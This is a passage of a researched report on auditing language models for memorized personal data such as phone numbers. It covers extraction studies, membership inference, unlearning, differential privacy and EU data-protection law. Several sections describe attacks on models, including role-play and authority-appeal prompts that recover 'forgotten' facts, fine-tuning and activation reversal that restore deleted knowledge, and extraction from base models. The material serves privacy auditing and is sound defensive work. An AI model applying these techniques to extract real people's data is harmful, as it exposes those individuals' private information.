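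A judge model then removed implausible values. The researchers searched GitHub for the rest and kept those with 1 to 100 matches. Two researchers read the matching files to decide whether each value was real personal information or only an example. The table gives averages per model.

| Stage | GPT models | DeepSeek models | DeepSeek, phone numbers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test cases requested | 6,000 | 6,000 | 600 |
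| Plausible values | 1,489 | 1,457 | 132 |
| Values with 1–100 GitHub matches | 302 | 195 | 2 |
| Confirmed by reviewers | 106 | 80 | 2 |

The manual review removed well over half of the values that the search matched, so an automatic search alone would have greatly inflated the count. Before the manual review, the search had found no match for 130 of the 132 plausible phone numbers.

Ge and colleagues call their totals a conservative lower bound because repositories may have changed or disappeared since training. Their upper limit of 100 matches removes stock examples but also discards some real leaks, because a programmer's email address can appear in thousands of files, and models memorize repeated values most readily.

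However, they did not measure chance matches. There are only about 35,000 plausible dates of birth, so an invented one may well belong to somebody whose record is on GitHub. With gpt-oss-120b, the reviewers confirmed 18 dates of birth and 18 email addresses. Secret keys are better evidence because a long random key is almost impossible to match by chance, and DeepSeek-R1 produced nine confirmed keys.

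Some values may also have been copied from the prompts, which included fragments of earlier confirmed leaks. The researchers do not report checking for this. But the method still recovered 57 of the 99 leaks without these fragments, so copying probably explains a minority of them at most.

The DeepSeek results were 13 leaks per thousand test cases, or 17 to 19 per thousand accepted responses. The total amount of personal data in the corpus is unknown, so neither figure measures the share of it that the models reveal. Small differences between the models mean little, because the published tables contain inconsistencies, such as more accepted responses about dates of birth than requests for them.

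### Asking the people concerned

People can recognize their own phone number even if it has never been online. *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) describes an audit that relies on people's knowledge of their own personal details.

The researchers first ran a test without volunteers on three small downloadable models (Qwen3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B) and five commercial services, including GPT-4o and GPT-5. They compared 100 famous people with 100 invented names on 50 kinds of information, from native language to phone number. For each kind, they wrote up to five versions of a sentence such as "Jane Doe lives in", added the first two characters of a possible answer, and had the model complete it. They took the two characters from the true answers and from 20 random pairs. To reduce the effect of answers that are common for everyone, they compared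 the results with those for "this person".

A confidence score, which is high when the model's answers converge on one value, was generally higher for famous people than for invented names. The larger services were more accurate than the small models, with an average F1 score of 0.48 compared with 0.22. F1 combines the share of answers that are right with the share of true facts they cover, and its maximum is 1.

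Confidence did not reliably indicate whether an answer was right. Many models repeatedly gave "ambidextrous" for handedness and "+1" for a phone number. On famous people's phone numbers, precision was zero for the three downloadable models and 0.91 for Grok-3. The scoring accepted partial and similar values, so Grok-3 may not have produced complete numbers.

Ordinary people probably fall somewhere between famous people and invented ones. Even among researchers, public prominence only partly predicts whether a model recognizes someone. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, found that citations explain only about a third of the variation in recognition.

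Staufer and Morehouse then recruited 303 residents of 19 EU countries, who entered their names, chose three kinds of information and judged the answers. To limit costs, they used only GPT-4o for this part, so the study did not test an open-weight model on ordinary people.

| Information | People who chose it | Top answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 105 | 94% |
| Native language | 56 | 77% |
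| Eye colour | 54 | 72% |
| Place of birth | 39 | 38% |
| Occupation | 30 | 7% |
| Date of birth | 44 | 4% |
| Medical condition | 9 | 0% |
| Phone number | 4 | 0% |

A test on four people is far too small to show that GPT-4o does not reveal phone numbers. Even a model that could reveal half of all phone numbers would reveal none of the four about 6% of the time. In a separate survey of 155 people, respondents were most concerned about phone numbers, but hardly any chose to test their own. An audit that lets volunteers choose what to test will tend to collect the least evidence about the data that worries them most.

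The correct answers do not show what the model has memorized, either, because the output looks the same whatever its origin. *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits*, a companion paper by Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (2026), lists four possible origins of a correct answer: a memorized record, an inference from cues, a combination of indirect identifiers in the training data, and a guess based on what is common in the population.

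Staufer and Morehouse offer weak evidence that GPT-4o knew something about individuals rather than simply guessing. It was often right about less common traits such as blue eyes, whereas a model that always guessed the most common colour would have answered "brown". But the prompts contained the first two letters of the true answer. Every random pair included a vowel, so "bl" could only have come from someone's real eye colour. The comparison with "this person" should remove some of this effect.

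Participants also reported that 61% of answers were correct for information they had seen or put online, compared with 32% for other information. This fits memorization, but easily guessed facts are often online too, such as sex or gender, which participants said was online in 87% of cases. A fairer test would compare accuracy on date of birth between people who have it online and people who do not. Names also provided clues, as accuracy was 50% for people who thought their name revealed their background and 28% for those who thought it did not.

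A full date of birth is harder to guess, with odds of less than 1 in 35,000. But if the two-character hint gives the day of the month, only about 1,200 combinations of month and year remain.

Auditors of open-weight models can test for memorized personal data without revealing part of the answer in the prompt. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) describes a method called WikiMem, which treats personal data as a link between a person, a property and a value that someone can recover from the model. The auditor puts the true value and 100 alternatives into the same sentence and reads the probability the model assigns to each. If the true value ranks first in most wordings, it counts as memorized, though the model may still infer an easy value from the person's name.

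### Datasets and individuals

Another kind of audit checks whether a developer trained on a whole collection, such as a forum or a set of patents. *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) tested such a method, which needs only the model's outputs, in November 2026 on 19 open-weight checkpoints with known training data.

The model predicts the next token of a document twice, once from the document alone and once with extracts from three similar documents placed in front. Extra context usually helps with unfamiliar text. With memorized text, it more often disturbs a prediction that was already right. The score is the share of changed predictions that got worse:

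score = worse / (worse + better)

For a patent text in the Pile, the context made 11 of Pythia's predictions worse and 2 better, a score of 0.85. For a patent text from 2025, it made 1 worse and 10 better, a score of 0.09. The context changes the predictions for few tokens, so Lau and colleagues test only 16 per document, choosing words that also occur in the added extracts. A test of 100 documents takes at most 3,200 queries.

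The average AUC for telling training collections from other collections was 0.95 across the 11 base models. Further training as an assistant left this AUC unchanged or slightly higher in most models. The AUC for single documents was about 0.74 across seven models.

Both figures may overstate membership. The comparison texts all date from after the training cutoff, and some are different kinds of writing. The model also makes more correct predictions on predictable text, so the context can spoil more of them, and an easy document can resemble a memorized one. Lau and colleagues argue that a difference in subject matter alone would not make helpful context harmful, but they accept that the dates may affect the result.

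For Kimi-K2.6, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose training corpora are secret, the method scored collections that the developers had probably used close to texts from 2026. The results were therefore inconclusive for the models that most need an outside audit. Strong models already predict common text so well that few predictions change.

Even a reliable test of whether a model trained on a collection of text, such as a forum, would support only a limited conclusion about one person. A positive result would make it more likely that a member's post was in the training data, but the developer may have filtered that post out, and the model may not have memorized it. A negative result would not rule out that the training data included the member's phone number from another site.

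The exception is a collection written by one person, such as hundreds of blog posts. The writer could test the posts as a dataset, ideally against similar posts they never published. A positive result would be evidence that the model was trained on the blog, but not that it reveals the address on the contact page. In an October 2026 keynote, the language technology researcher Ivan Habernal likewise described membership inference as evidence, not definitive proof, according to RC Trust's *When language models remember too much*.

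### One phone number from start to finish

Suppose an auditor asks a downloaded chat model how to reach Jane Doe, a physiotherapist, and the model gives a ten-digit phone number. Nobody outside the company that trained the model knows what the training corpus contained. The auditor can run the following checks in order.

1. Save the evidence and inspect the input. The record should include the exact prompt, model version, settings, date and number of attempts, much as Staufer and colleagues recommend. If the number was in the prompt or in a document fetched by the software, the model may only have copied it, and the test provides no evidence about the weights. If not, the auditor can conclude that the model generated something in the format of a phone number.

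2. Ask Jane Doe whether it is hers. If she says no, the model has not disclosed her current number, although it may have produced an old one or somebody else's. If she says yes, it has disclosed her number, whether it memorized the number or guessed it.

3. Count the chances for a lucky guess. If the model knows the first six digits and invents the last four, each different number it tries has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. With only one person and one attempt, luck is very unlikely. An auditor who tested 500 people and got 20 different numbers for each should expect about one lucky hit, so the strongest conclusion from a single hit is that the model may have guessed. Repeating the prompt does not settle the matter, because models also repeat wrong numbers.

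4. Change the name. If other physiotherapists and invented people get the same number, it may be a clinic's main line or a default answer, and the auditor cannot conclude that the model links it to Jane Doe. If only her name produces it and luck is very unlikely, the model has probably memorized the number and associates it with her. It may still have combined two pages, such as a staff list and a clinic's contact page.

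5. Test the base model, if the developer has released it. If it also produces the number, the source was probably in the pretraining data. If only the chat model does, post-training is a possible source, but the base model may simply need a different prompt.

6. Look for a source. Archived pages and downloaded datasets should come first, since typing a private number into a search engine discloses it to another company. A page from before the model's release with her name and number is a likely source. A page that appeared later cannot be the source, though it may repeat an older one. If the auditor finds nothing, the source remains unknown. Private data is one explanation, and a deleted page is another.

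7. Ask the developer to search the corpus, including the post-training data and different ways of writing the number. A match makes this a verified leak, and the earlier checks support memorization as the explanation. If a complete search finds nothing, a guess becomes more likely. If the developer refuses, the auditor can report a disclosure and probable memorization, but not a verified leak.

If the model had refused or given a wrong number, the auditor could conclude only that those prompts had failed. Jane Doe could then supply her real number, and the auditor could compare its probability with those of the other 9,999 numbers that share its first six digits. This comparison fairly tests whether a high rank is luck, because her number did not come from the model's output. If her number ranks first after her name but not after other people's names, the model probably holds information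 about it, even though no prompt has yet extracted it.

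## Tests of whether personal data have been removed

Developers try to keep personal data out of a model's output by cleaning the corpus, by training in a way that limits memorization, or by changing the finished model. To find out whether any of this worked, an auditor measures leakage with and without the change, using the same prompts, number of attempts and rules for a match. The auditor also needs a model that never trained on the data in question, because even that model will guess some answers. The share of leakage removed is then

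share removed = (L_before − L_after) / (L_before − L_never)

Published tests often leave out the last of these three measurements.

### Removing duplicates before training

Models mostly leak identifiers that are repeated in their training data, so deleting repeated documents seems an obvious remedy. EleutherAI trained some Pythia models on the ordinary Pile and others on a deduplicated version, and Nasr and colleagues generated a billion tokens from each of four of these models.

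| Model | Output tokens in a match | Unique 50-token sequences | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.453% | 811,384 | 4.37 million |
| Pythia 1.4B, deduplicated | 0.578% | 837,582 | 4.15 million |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.548% | 1,281,172 | 6.76 million |
| Pythia 6.9B, deduplicated | 0.596% | 1,313,758 | 6.76 million |

Overall, deduplication made almost no difference. The share of memorized text in the smaller model's output was over a quarter higher after deduplication, but the model produced only 3% more distinct memorized sequences, and the estimated total number of such sequences was 5% lower.

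Repeated values can still leak the most, because the repetition figures compare values within a set of models, whereas the Pythia comparison adds up everything each model reveals. Deduplication may protect someone whose page had 200 copies but slightly raise the risk for everyone else. EleutherAI trained both versions on about the same number of tokens, so the deduplicated model went through its smaller corpus roughly one and a half times.

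Removing duplicate documents also leaves many repeated details in place. Fifty different emails with the same signature are not duplicates, so the phone number in the signature still occurs 50 times. A better audit would pick records that had some of their copies removed and compare their extraction probabilities in the two models.

### Training a model to forget

The surest way to remove someone's data is to train the model again without it, which costs far too much to do for every request. Unlearning tries to get the same result by training the finished model a little further. The developer puts what should go into a "forget set" and what should stay into a "retain set". A basic method then minimizes

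α × (average log P(answer | question) on the forget set) − (average log P(answer | question) on the retain set)

This lowers the probability of the unwanted answers and keeps the probability of the others high, with α setting the balance. An older method, gradient ascent, uses only the forget set. It has no limit on how far the probability of the unwanted answers can fall, so too much of this training damages the whole model.

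Newer methods change the model less drastically. Negative preference optimization (NPO) measures the change against a copy of the original model, and SimNPO is a simpler variant. AltPO also rewards plausible false answers. RMU redirects the internal activations that text from the forget set produces. Model editing usually changes less. It makes a small, calculated adjustment to the weights in a few layers so that a prompt for Jane Doe's phone number leads to a different answer.

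Some kinds of memorization are easier to remove than others. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) tested methods for removing news articles from a model, comparing the results with a model retrained without those articles. Its own method reduced word-for-word copying to the retrained model's level and kept 91% of the original model's usefulness. On questions about the articles, no method it tested matched the retrained model while keeping more than two thirds of the original's usefulness. A phone number can leak either way, as part of a copied page or as the answer to a question.

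### Two forgotten authors

Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, recovered supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3% of tests. Their paper, *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, used TOFU, a benchmark with 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on the whole benchmark and tried six ways of making it forget some of the authors. Two methods changed only the model's input and did poorly, so the team attacked the other four, after using each to remove two authors.

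Another model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote the attacking prompts in eight styles, including role play, appeals to authority and multiple choice, and revised those that failed. Applying the eight styles to 40 questions gave 320 tests per method. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.2 counted as a recovered fact.

| Unlearning method | Forget quality | Facts recovered |
|---|---|---|
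| None | – | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |

Forget quality, the standard score on TOFU, is the p-value from a statistical test of whether the model behaves differently from one that never trained on the two authors to be forgotten. *Co-LMLM* (2026) treats anything above 0.05 as effective forgetting. But a high p-value means only that the test found no difference, and a test with 40 questions can easily miss one.

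Simple "direct" prompts, which told the model to answer from its training data and give the full facts, recovered them 77.5% to 82.5% of the time.

The recovery rates are less reliable. The judge gave a score of 0.739 to one model's made-up answer that an author's parents were an architect and a journalist, when the correct answer was a florist and a game developer. A person who checked ten answers agreed with the judge on seven.

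Gupta and colleagues also did not report attacks on a model that had never trained on the authors. In their main example, a SimNPO model correctly gave Kuwait City as the birthplace of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, which anyone might guess from the name. *Forget What Comes Next* used the same 40-question set, and its retrained model could answer at least two of the questions without having seen the answers.

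NPO reduced recovery from 87.5% to 72.8%, but the share of leakage it removed depends on the missing control, a model that never saw the facts. If that model would score 0% under the same attacks, NPO removed 17% of the leakage, whereas if it would score 70%, NPO removed 84%.

However, some of the recovered answers cannot be guesses. After NPO, the model repeated a 27-word sentence about an author's parents verbatim from its training data. The study therefore shows that some facts remained recoverable after unlearning, but not how many. It also used invented facts learned in a short fine-tuning run, and phone numbers repeated throughout a pretraining corpus may be harder to remove.

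### Deletion in one language

Gupta and colleagues also translated the questions into seven languages, and only 2.95% of the answers leaked. But they did not report a figure for the model before unlearning, and it may never have answered well in those languages.

In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B on the TOFU facts in English and tested it in five languages. Before any deletion, it scored 93 out of 100 in English but 10 to 15 in Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. When the researchers asked in German but told the model to reply in English, its score rose by 61 points. An auditor who asked only for German answers would have missed most of what the model had learned.

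The language used for unlearning mattered even more. Unlearning the facts in English cut the English score from 93 to about 3, but unlearning them in German cut it only to about 76, and in Chinese to about 86. A developer who deletes a record in the language of the person's request, rather than the language of the training text, may therefore remove very little.

A model may also have learned the same details in several languages. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning*, invented 40 people with birthdays, religions and other personal details, trained two models on them in five languages, and then deleted some of the details in English only. Llama 2 still gave the exact answer to 36% of the English questions about the deleted details, 57% of the German ones, and 64% of those in Chinese, Korean and Russian.

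The other model, Qwen2, scored zero in every language except Chinese because it answered almost everything in Chinese, so its answers did not match the expected English or German text. The zeros could be mistaken for successful forgetting, but Qwen2's scores for the people it was supposed to remember had also fallen to almost zero outside Chinese, which should make any auditor suspicious.

These studies all used invented people. Nazare and colleagues extracted real identifiers with translated prompts. They note that researchers have hardly tested whether deleting a real record in English also stops a model from revealing it in another language.

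### Hidden or gone

A model may stop giving an answer while the information stays in its weights. The Chinese outlet 新智元 reported in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026) that Anthropic looked for this in 23 models that had undergone unlearning to remove hacking knowledge. Some scored little better than chance on multiple-choice questions. But when the researchers compared the probabilities of the full answers, 14 of the 23 still gave the right one the highest probability for most questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

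In several of the models, which each had about 460,000 neurons, resetting a few dozen neurons to their earlier state made some of the correct answers rank first again. The tests did not involve personal data, but the unlearning methods included NPO and SimNPO.

Xiang and colleagues found similar evidence in the TOFU models. They calculated how a model's activations shifted when it unlearned one set of authors, then reversed that shift while the model answered questions about other authors it had unlearned. This recovered about half of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma 2. An outsider would gain little from the method because it requires the original model, which still has the facts. A developer has both versions and could use the method to check the deletion.

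Anyone with the weights can retrain the model to test whether data have been removed. 新智元 describes a 2024 experiment in which Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the deleted facts, then tested them on other deleted facts that could not be inferred from the first group. Accuracy returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. If fine-tuning on other people's records brings back Jane Doe's number, the number was probably still in the weights.

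A failed retraining attack does not prove that the data have been removed. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), retraining recovered almost nothing from models that unlearning had barely changed, because they had lost almost nothing. It also recovered very little from three versions of Llama 3.1 8B that unlearning had badly damaged. An auditor should therefore check that the model has stopped giving the facts and still works normally before treating a failed attack as evidence of removal.

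Indirect questions can also recover deleted facts. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026), most models revealed more deleted facts through questions that needed several steps of reasoning than through direct ones. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) found that related facts left in a model can be enough to infer the missing one. If a model no longer names Jane Doe's employer but still lists her among a clinic's staff, the deletion does little to protect her. A model retrained without her own web page might reveal the same fact, so making a model behave like a retrained one does not always protect the person.

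### Private training from the start

Differential privacy limits memorization during training, so there should be less to remove afterwards. Google used it throughout the pretraining of VaultGemma, an open-weight model with one billion parameters. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

The guarantee applies to single sequences of 1,024 tokens, not to people. A sequence may contain several short documents or part of a long one. The training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts separately, so ε for all seven together is 14. The formal protection is therefore weakest for repeated details, which ordinary models leak most.

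In a test for memorization, VaultGemma received 50-token prefixes from about a million training samples. It reproduced none of the continuations, either exactly or with up to 10% of the text changed, while every earlier Gemma model had memorized a detectable amount.

This is a good result, but it doesn't prove that the model memorized nothing. Finding no cases in a million random samples is consistent with a rate of up to about three per million, at 95% confidence. The corpus had 13 trillion tokens, or nearly 13 billion sequences, so tens of thousands of sequences could still contain a memorized passage. The test also looked for 50-token passages, not phone numbers. Part of the improvement may come from the model's small size, since the smallest Gemma 2 model, which had the same kind of training data, is twice as large.

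VaultGemma is also much less capable than an ordinary model of its size, as these benchmark scores show.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, school science questions | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a sensible continuation | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues compare VaultGemma's usefulness to that of non-private models from about five years earlier. It also makes more factual errors than Gemma 3. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), its average factual accuracy on science topics was 39.5%, against 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B and 39.1% for GPT-2. Google DeepMind's *VaultGemma* page lists only the one-billion-parameter version, so nobody can yet tell from this family how a larger private model would perform.

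Co-LMLM keeps many facts in an external store, where a developer can delete them one by one. On the TOFU benchmark, deleting facts this way passed the standard forgetting test without making the model less useful. However, if people download the store along with the model before a deletion, their copies will still contain the deleted entries.

### Copies already in circulation

Removal is harder to certify for an open-weight model because the developer cannot limit how anyone tests it. Unlearning may make Jane Doe's number too improbable for greedy decoding to produce, but someone who samples repeatedly may still get it. They can also change the prompt or its language, or fine-tune the model on similar records.

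A developer can test against known attacks, but someone who knows which unlearning method was used can design a new attack. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that no standard benchmark covers attackers who have the model's weights and adapt to the unlearning method. It concludes that existing results cannot certify that a deletion will withstand such attackers.

Even a perfect deletion changes only the new version of a model. Google's Gemma models passed a billion downloads in August 2026, as Farabet and Lacombe (2026) announced in *Inside the Gemmaverse*. Developers had published more than 100,000 variants of them, according to IT之家's *谷歌开源端侧模型家族 Gemma 总下载量破 10 亿次，派生超 10 万个变体* (2026).

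Releasing a corrected model could draw attention to the data that was removed. Anyone with both versions of the model can compare the probabilities each assigns to the same text, and a phone number whose probability has dropped sharply may be one that somebody asked the developer to delete.

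## What data protection law asks of an audit

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, defined as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. It applies when a developer collects web pages containing people's phone numbers and trains a model on them. Lawyers and regulators disagree about whether it also applies to the finished weights. If the weights count as personal data, any organization that stores, shares or runs them may need a legal basis for doing so, and people can ask to have their details removed from the weights. If they don't count, the law still applies to the training data and to the model's inputs and outputs, but not to the weights.

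### The European standard for an anonymous model

In September 2024, Ireland's data protection authority put this question to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the national authorities agree on how to apply the GDPR. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) tells authorities to decide case by case. A model designed to give out personal data from its training, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, cannot be anonymous. Any other model trained on personal data is anonymous only if it meets two conditions:

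- the likelihood of someone extracting training data about a person directly from the model is insignificant
- the likelihood of someone obtaining such data through queries, deliberately or by accident, is also insignificant.

Both conditions must hold for every person in the training data, so a low average extraction rate is not enough if the model exposes a few people completely.

The EDPB sets no numerical threshold for "insignificant". Authorities must consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the developer or anyone else, including people who were not meant to have the model. The factors include what else an attacker might know, the cost and time needed to find it out, the available technology, and how the developer released the model. An auditor has to make choices based on these factors anyway. An attacker's knowledge determines which prompts are realistic, and the time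 and money available determine how many attempts to allow.

An attacker can easily extract a phone number that a prompt produces 0.1% of the time, but may need millions of attempts to extract one that is a thousand times less likely. The opinion does not specify where between these two rates the likelihood of extraction becomes insignificant.

An unknown number of people can use unknown methods on a public model, whereas only employees can query an internal one. The EDPB accepts that authorities may therefore require different levels of testing for the two. It also notes that measures applied to a model's outputs may reduce leaks through queries without reducing direct extraction. An audit of an open-weight model should therefore test the weights without any filters.

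Authorities may expect a developer to have tried attacks including membership inference, attribute inference (working out a person's characteristics), regurgitation of training text, and reconstruction of training data. A model's resistance to one attack is not evidence that it would resist another.

Authorities can also ask for documents that outside auditors rarely see, including risk assessments, the web addresses of data sources, the measures taken for each source, and reports of who tested the model, when and how. A developer that calls its model anonymous has to support that claim. If an authority cannot confirm from the evidence that the anonymization measures were effective, it can find that the developer has failed to meet its duty to demonstrate compliance. The authority does not have to prove a leak by extracting personal data first, as an outside auditor would.

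### The case that models store no personal data

Five months before the EDPB's opinion, Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) had reached a different conclusion. It argued in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) that a language model contains no personal data, even if the developer trained it on such data.

Hamburg's data protection authority bases its main argument on tokens, the pieces into which a model splits text. The name "Mia Müller" becomes pieces such as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", which also occur in unrelated words, and the model's weights record how such pieces tend to follow one another. The EU's Court of Justice has treated IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers as personal data because they can point to a particular person. The Hamburg authority finds no such link in a token or in the numbers that relate tokens to one another. It also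 rejects a comparison with encryption, since no key can restore the complete training data. Denmark's authority took a similar view in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report.

The Hamburg authority also argues that extraction attacks may be both illegal and disproportionately difficult, because they require expertise, a copy of the training data to check the results and, in some cases, the circumvention of safeguards. European case law disregards ways of identifying someone that meet either description.

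The EDPB's opinion does not accept the argument from tokens, because information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection, and software may be able to recover that information. Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025) likewise argue in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* that memorized personal data can bring the model itself under the GDPR, with duties that continue after training.

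The token argument would also imply that an ordinary text file contains no phone numbers, because the file stores each number as separate digits that occur in countless other numbers. The file does contain the phone number, because software can recover the digits in order. A model cannot recover most of its training text this way, so Hamburg's description is right for most of the corpus, but not for the passages that a model reproduces word for word.

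The argument that extracting personal data takes too much effort is weakest for open-weight models. A person with a base model has no refusals or filters to bypass, and GPT-J produced hundreds of real email addresses from a blank email header. Someone who obtains a phone number can also check it by calling, without access to the training data. Hamburg is right that an output can match a real person's details by chance, but this doesn't show that all matches are due to chance.

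The Swiss law firm VISCHER takes a position between the two. It regards the prompt as the key that identifies a person, and asks for each application whether anyone is reasonably likely to use that prompt. This test could work for a company's internal translation tool, where staff have little reason to ask about strangers. It is harder to apply to a model that anyone can download, because the model has no single application.

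The dispute matters less in practice than in law. Hamburg accepts that the GDPR covers personal data in a system's inputs and outputs, and it advises organizations that run a model locally to add protection against extraction. The dispute matters most in deciding whether someone may keep or share a model file that nobody is prompting.

California amended its consumer privacy law in 2024 to specify that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it. This wording refers to what a system can produce, so it avoids the debate about tokens.

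### French guidance and a public test library

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, has turned the EDPB's standard into a procedure. According to the CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), a developer that trains a model on personal data must always analyse whether the GDPR applies to the model, and will usually have to attack it to find out. Warning signs include names or exact birth dates in the training data, rare or duplicated records, a large number of parameters for the amount of data, and fine-tuning on personal data. For example, a developer must test a large language model that it trained on existing web datasets without changing them.

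The CNIL recommends starting with simple attacks. If one succeeds, the developer can stop and assume that all the personal data in the corpus are equally easy to extract, or keep testing to estimate the risk for each kind of data. In the CNIL's example, a hospital trains a model on public text and then fine-tunes it on pseudonymized medical reports. Simple queries extract personal data from the public text. The hospital can then assume the medical reports are equally exposed or test them separately with harder attacks. The GDPR applies whether the model reveals public web pages or medical information, but the necessary safeguards differ.

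A developer whose model is not anonymous has another option if it keeps the weights private. It can put the model inside a service with filters and access limits, and use of that service may fall outside the GDPR if attacks on it fail. Among other conditions, the CNIL requires that users cannot obtain the model itself, which rules out this option for published weights.

A model that its developer considered anonymous can lose that status if someone extracts personal data from it. The developer must then consider whether this is a data breach and, where people may be at risk, notify the CNIL within 72 hours. The developer is not necessarily at fault if it had tested and documented the model properly and an unforeseeable new attack succeeded. In serious cases, the CNIL may require the developer to retrain or withdraw the model.

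Few developers have suitable software for these tests, since most of what exists comes from research experiments. In June 2025, the CNIL, France's cybersecurity agency and two other public partners began an 18-month project called PANAME to build a shared library. The CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d’intérêt (AMI)* (2026), a call for volunteers, scheduled trials for the spring and publication of the library for autumn 2026. Applicants had to say what access they could provide, such as outputs, loss values or gradients, and could also say whether they had reference models, which allow stronger membership tests. A common library would make audits easier to compare, but it would not settle how much leakage the law allows.

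According to the call, such tests can also involve processing personal data themselves. An auditor who extracts real phone numbers, for example, then holds personal data. For the PANAME trials, the CNIL requires participants to have a legal basis, use safeguards such as a secure environment and restricted access, and make no decisions about individuals based on the results.

### A proposal to narrow the definition

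In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. Information would not count as personal data for an organization that had no reasonable means of identifying the person, even if someone else could identify them. The Commission said it was taking account of a September 2025 ruling on pseudonymized data, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

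Under the change, whether a language model's weights were personal data could have depended on who held them. A company running a downloaded model might have argued that the weights were not personal data in its hands because it lacked the skills to extract any, even if a researcher could. That argument would have been difficult to make where an ordinary prompt was enough to extract personal data.

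The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor opposed the new definition, according to GRC Report's *EU Data Watchdogs Back Digital Omnibus Simplification*. A draft that circulated among member states in February 2026 removed it, and France and Poland welcomed the removal in their comments, published in the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026). The compromise text of 21 May also left it out, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). In June 2026, the proposal was still before the Council, and the existing definition remained in force.

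### Legal ways to look inside the corpus

An outside auditor usually cannot search a secret training corpus, but a person whose data may be in it has a right of access. The CNIL's *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2024) explains that people can ask a developer for a copy of their data in the training set and for any available information about where it came from. Developers that collect web pages must keep the addresses of those pages for this purpose. Jane Doe could therefore ask the developer to search its corpus for her phone number, which might settle whether a number the model produced is a verified leak.

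A developer does not have to keep extra identifying information just to answer requests, so Jane Doe may need to supply the number, a username or a web address. The developer can also refuse excessive requests and must protect other people's data in the same documents.

If the GDPR applies to the model too, the CNIL recommends that developers prepare a set of prompts to check what the model has memorized about someone who asks, and give that person examples of the outputs. If the tests find nothing but cannot rule out memorization, developers should say so.

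Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. This duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. Under the official template, developers list the main datasets and the most heavily scraped web domains, but not individual pages, so a summary could show that a developer collected data from a large forum, but not that it kept one member's post.

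Models released under a free and open-source licence must have a summary too. The AI Act exempts their developers from some other documentation duties, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The exemption requires a licence that lets people use, modify and redistribute the model, so publishing the weights alone is not enough.

Publishing the whole corpus would make auditing much easier, but it could expose the people whose data it contains. The CNIL therefore does not recommend publication in every case (*The legal basis of legitimate interests*, 2024). A developer could instead give an authority or an independent auditor controlled access to search the corpus.

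### Which test answers which question

Personal data law raises several questions about a model, and they can't all be answered with a single leakage score. Neither the EDPB nor the CNIL sets a maximum extraction rate, a required number of attempts or a value of ε for differential privacy.

| Legal question | Relevant test | What a pass shows | What a fail shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymity: can someone obtain personal data from the model? | Extraction and inference attacks on the weights, with records the model never trained on for comparison | The attacks tried did not work, but others might | If the attack used reasonable means, the model is not anonymous and the GDPR applies |
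| Erasure: has the developer removed a person's data? | The same attacks before and after removal, compared with a model that never had the data | The new version reveals no more under these attacks than the comparison model | The new version still reveals the data, or removal cannot be confirmed |
| Accuracy: does the model give correct information about a person? | Varied prompts, with answers checked by that person or against reliable records | The answers tested were correct, although they may disclose private data | The model gives false information about the person, whether or not it memorized anything |
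| Security: do safeguards prevent unauthorized access to personal data? | Attacks on the service with its filters and limits, or directly on published weights | The safeguards resisted the attacks tried | The safeguards have a weakness, and the organization must check whether a data breach occurred |

A model's answer can pass a test for accuracy but fail one for anonymity, or the reverse. If a model outputs Jane Doe's correct phone number, the answer is accurate but may show that the model is not anonymous. An extraction test would not count a wrong number as a leak, but she may still object to it as false information. The CNIL treats statements about an identifiable person as personal data even when they are untrue.

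Responsibility for personal data in an output can depend on whether the model memorized the data or inferred it. According to the CNIL, if the model inferred it from personal data in the prompt, the user is responsible, rather than the provider of the generative AI system. An audit report that counts both kinds of output as leaks may therefore blame the wrong party.

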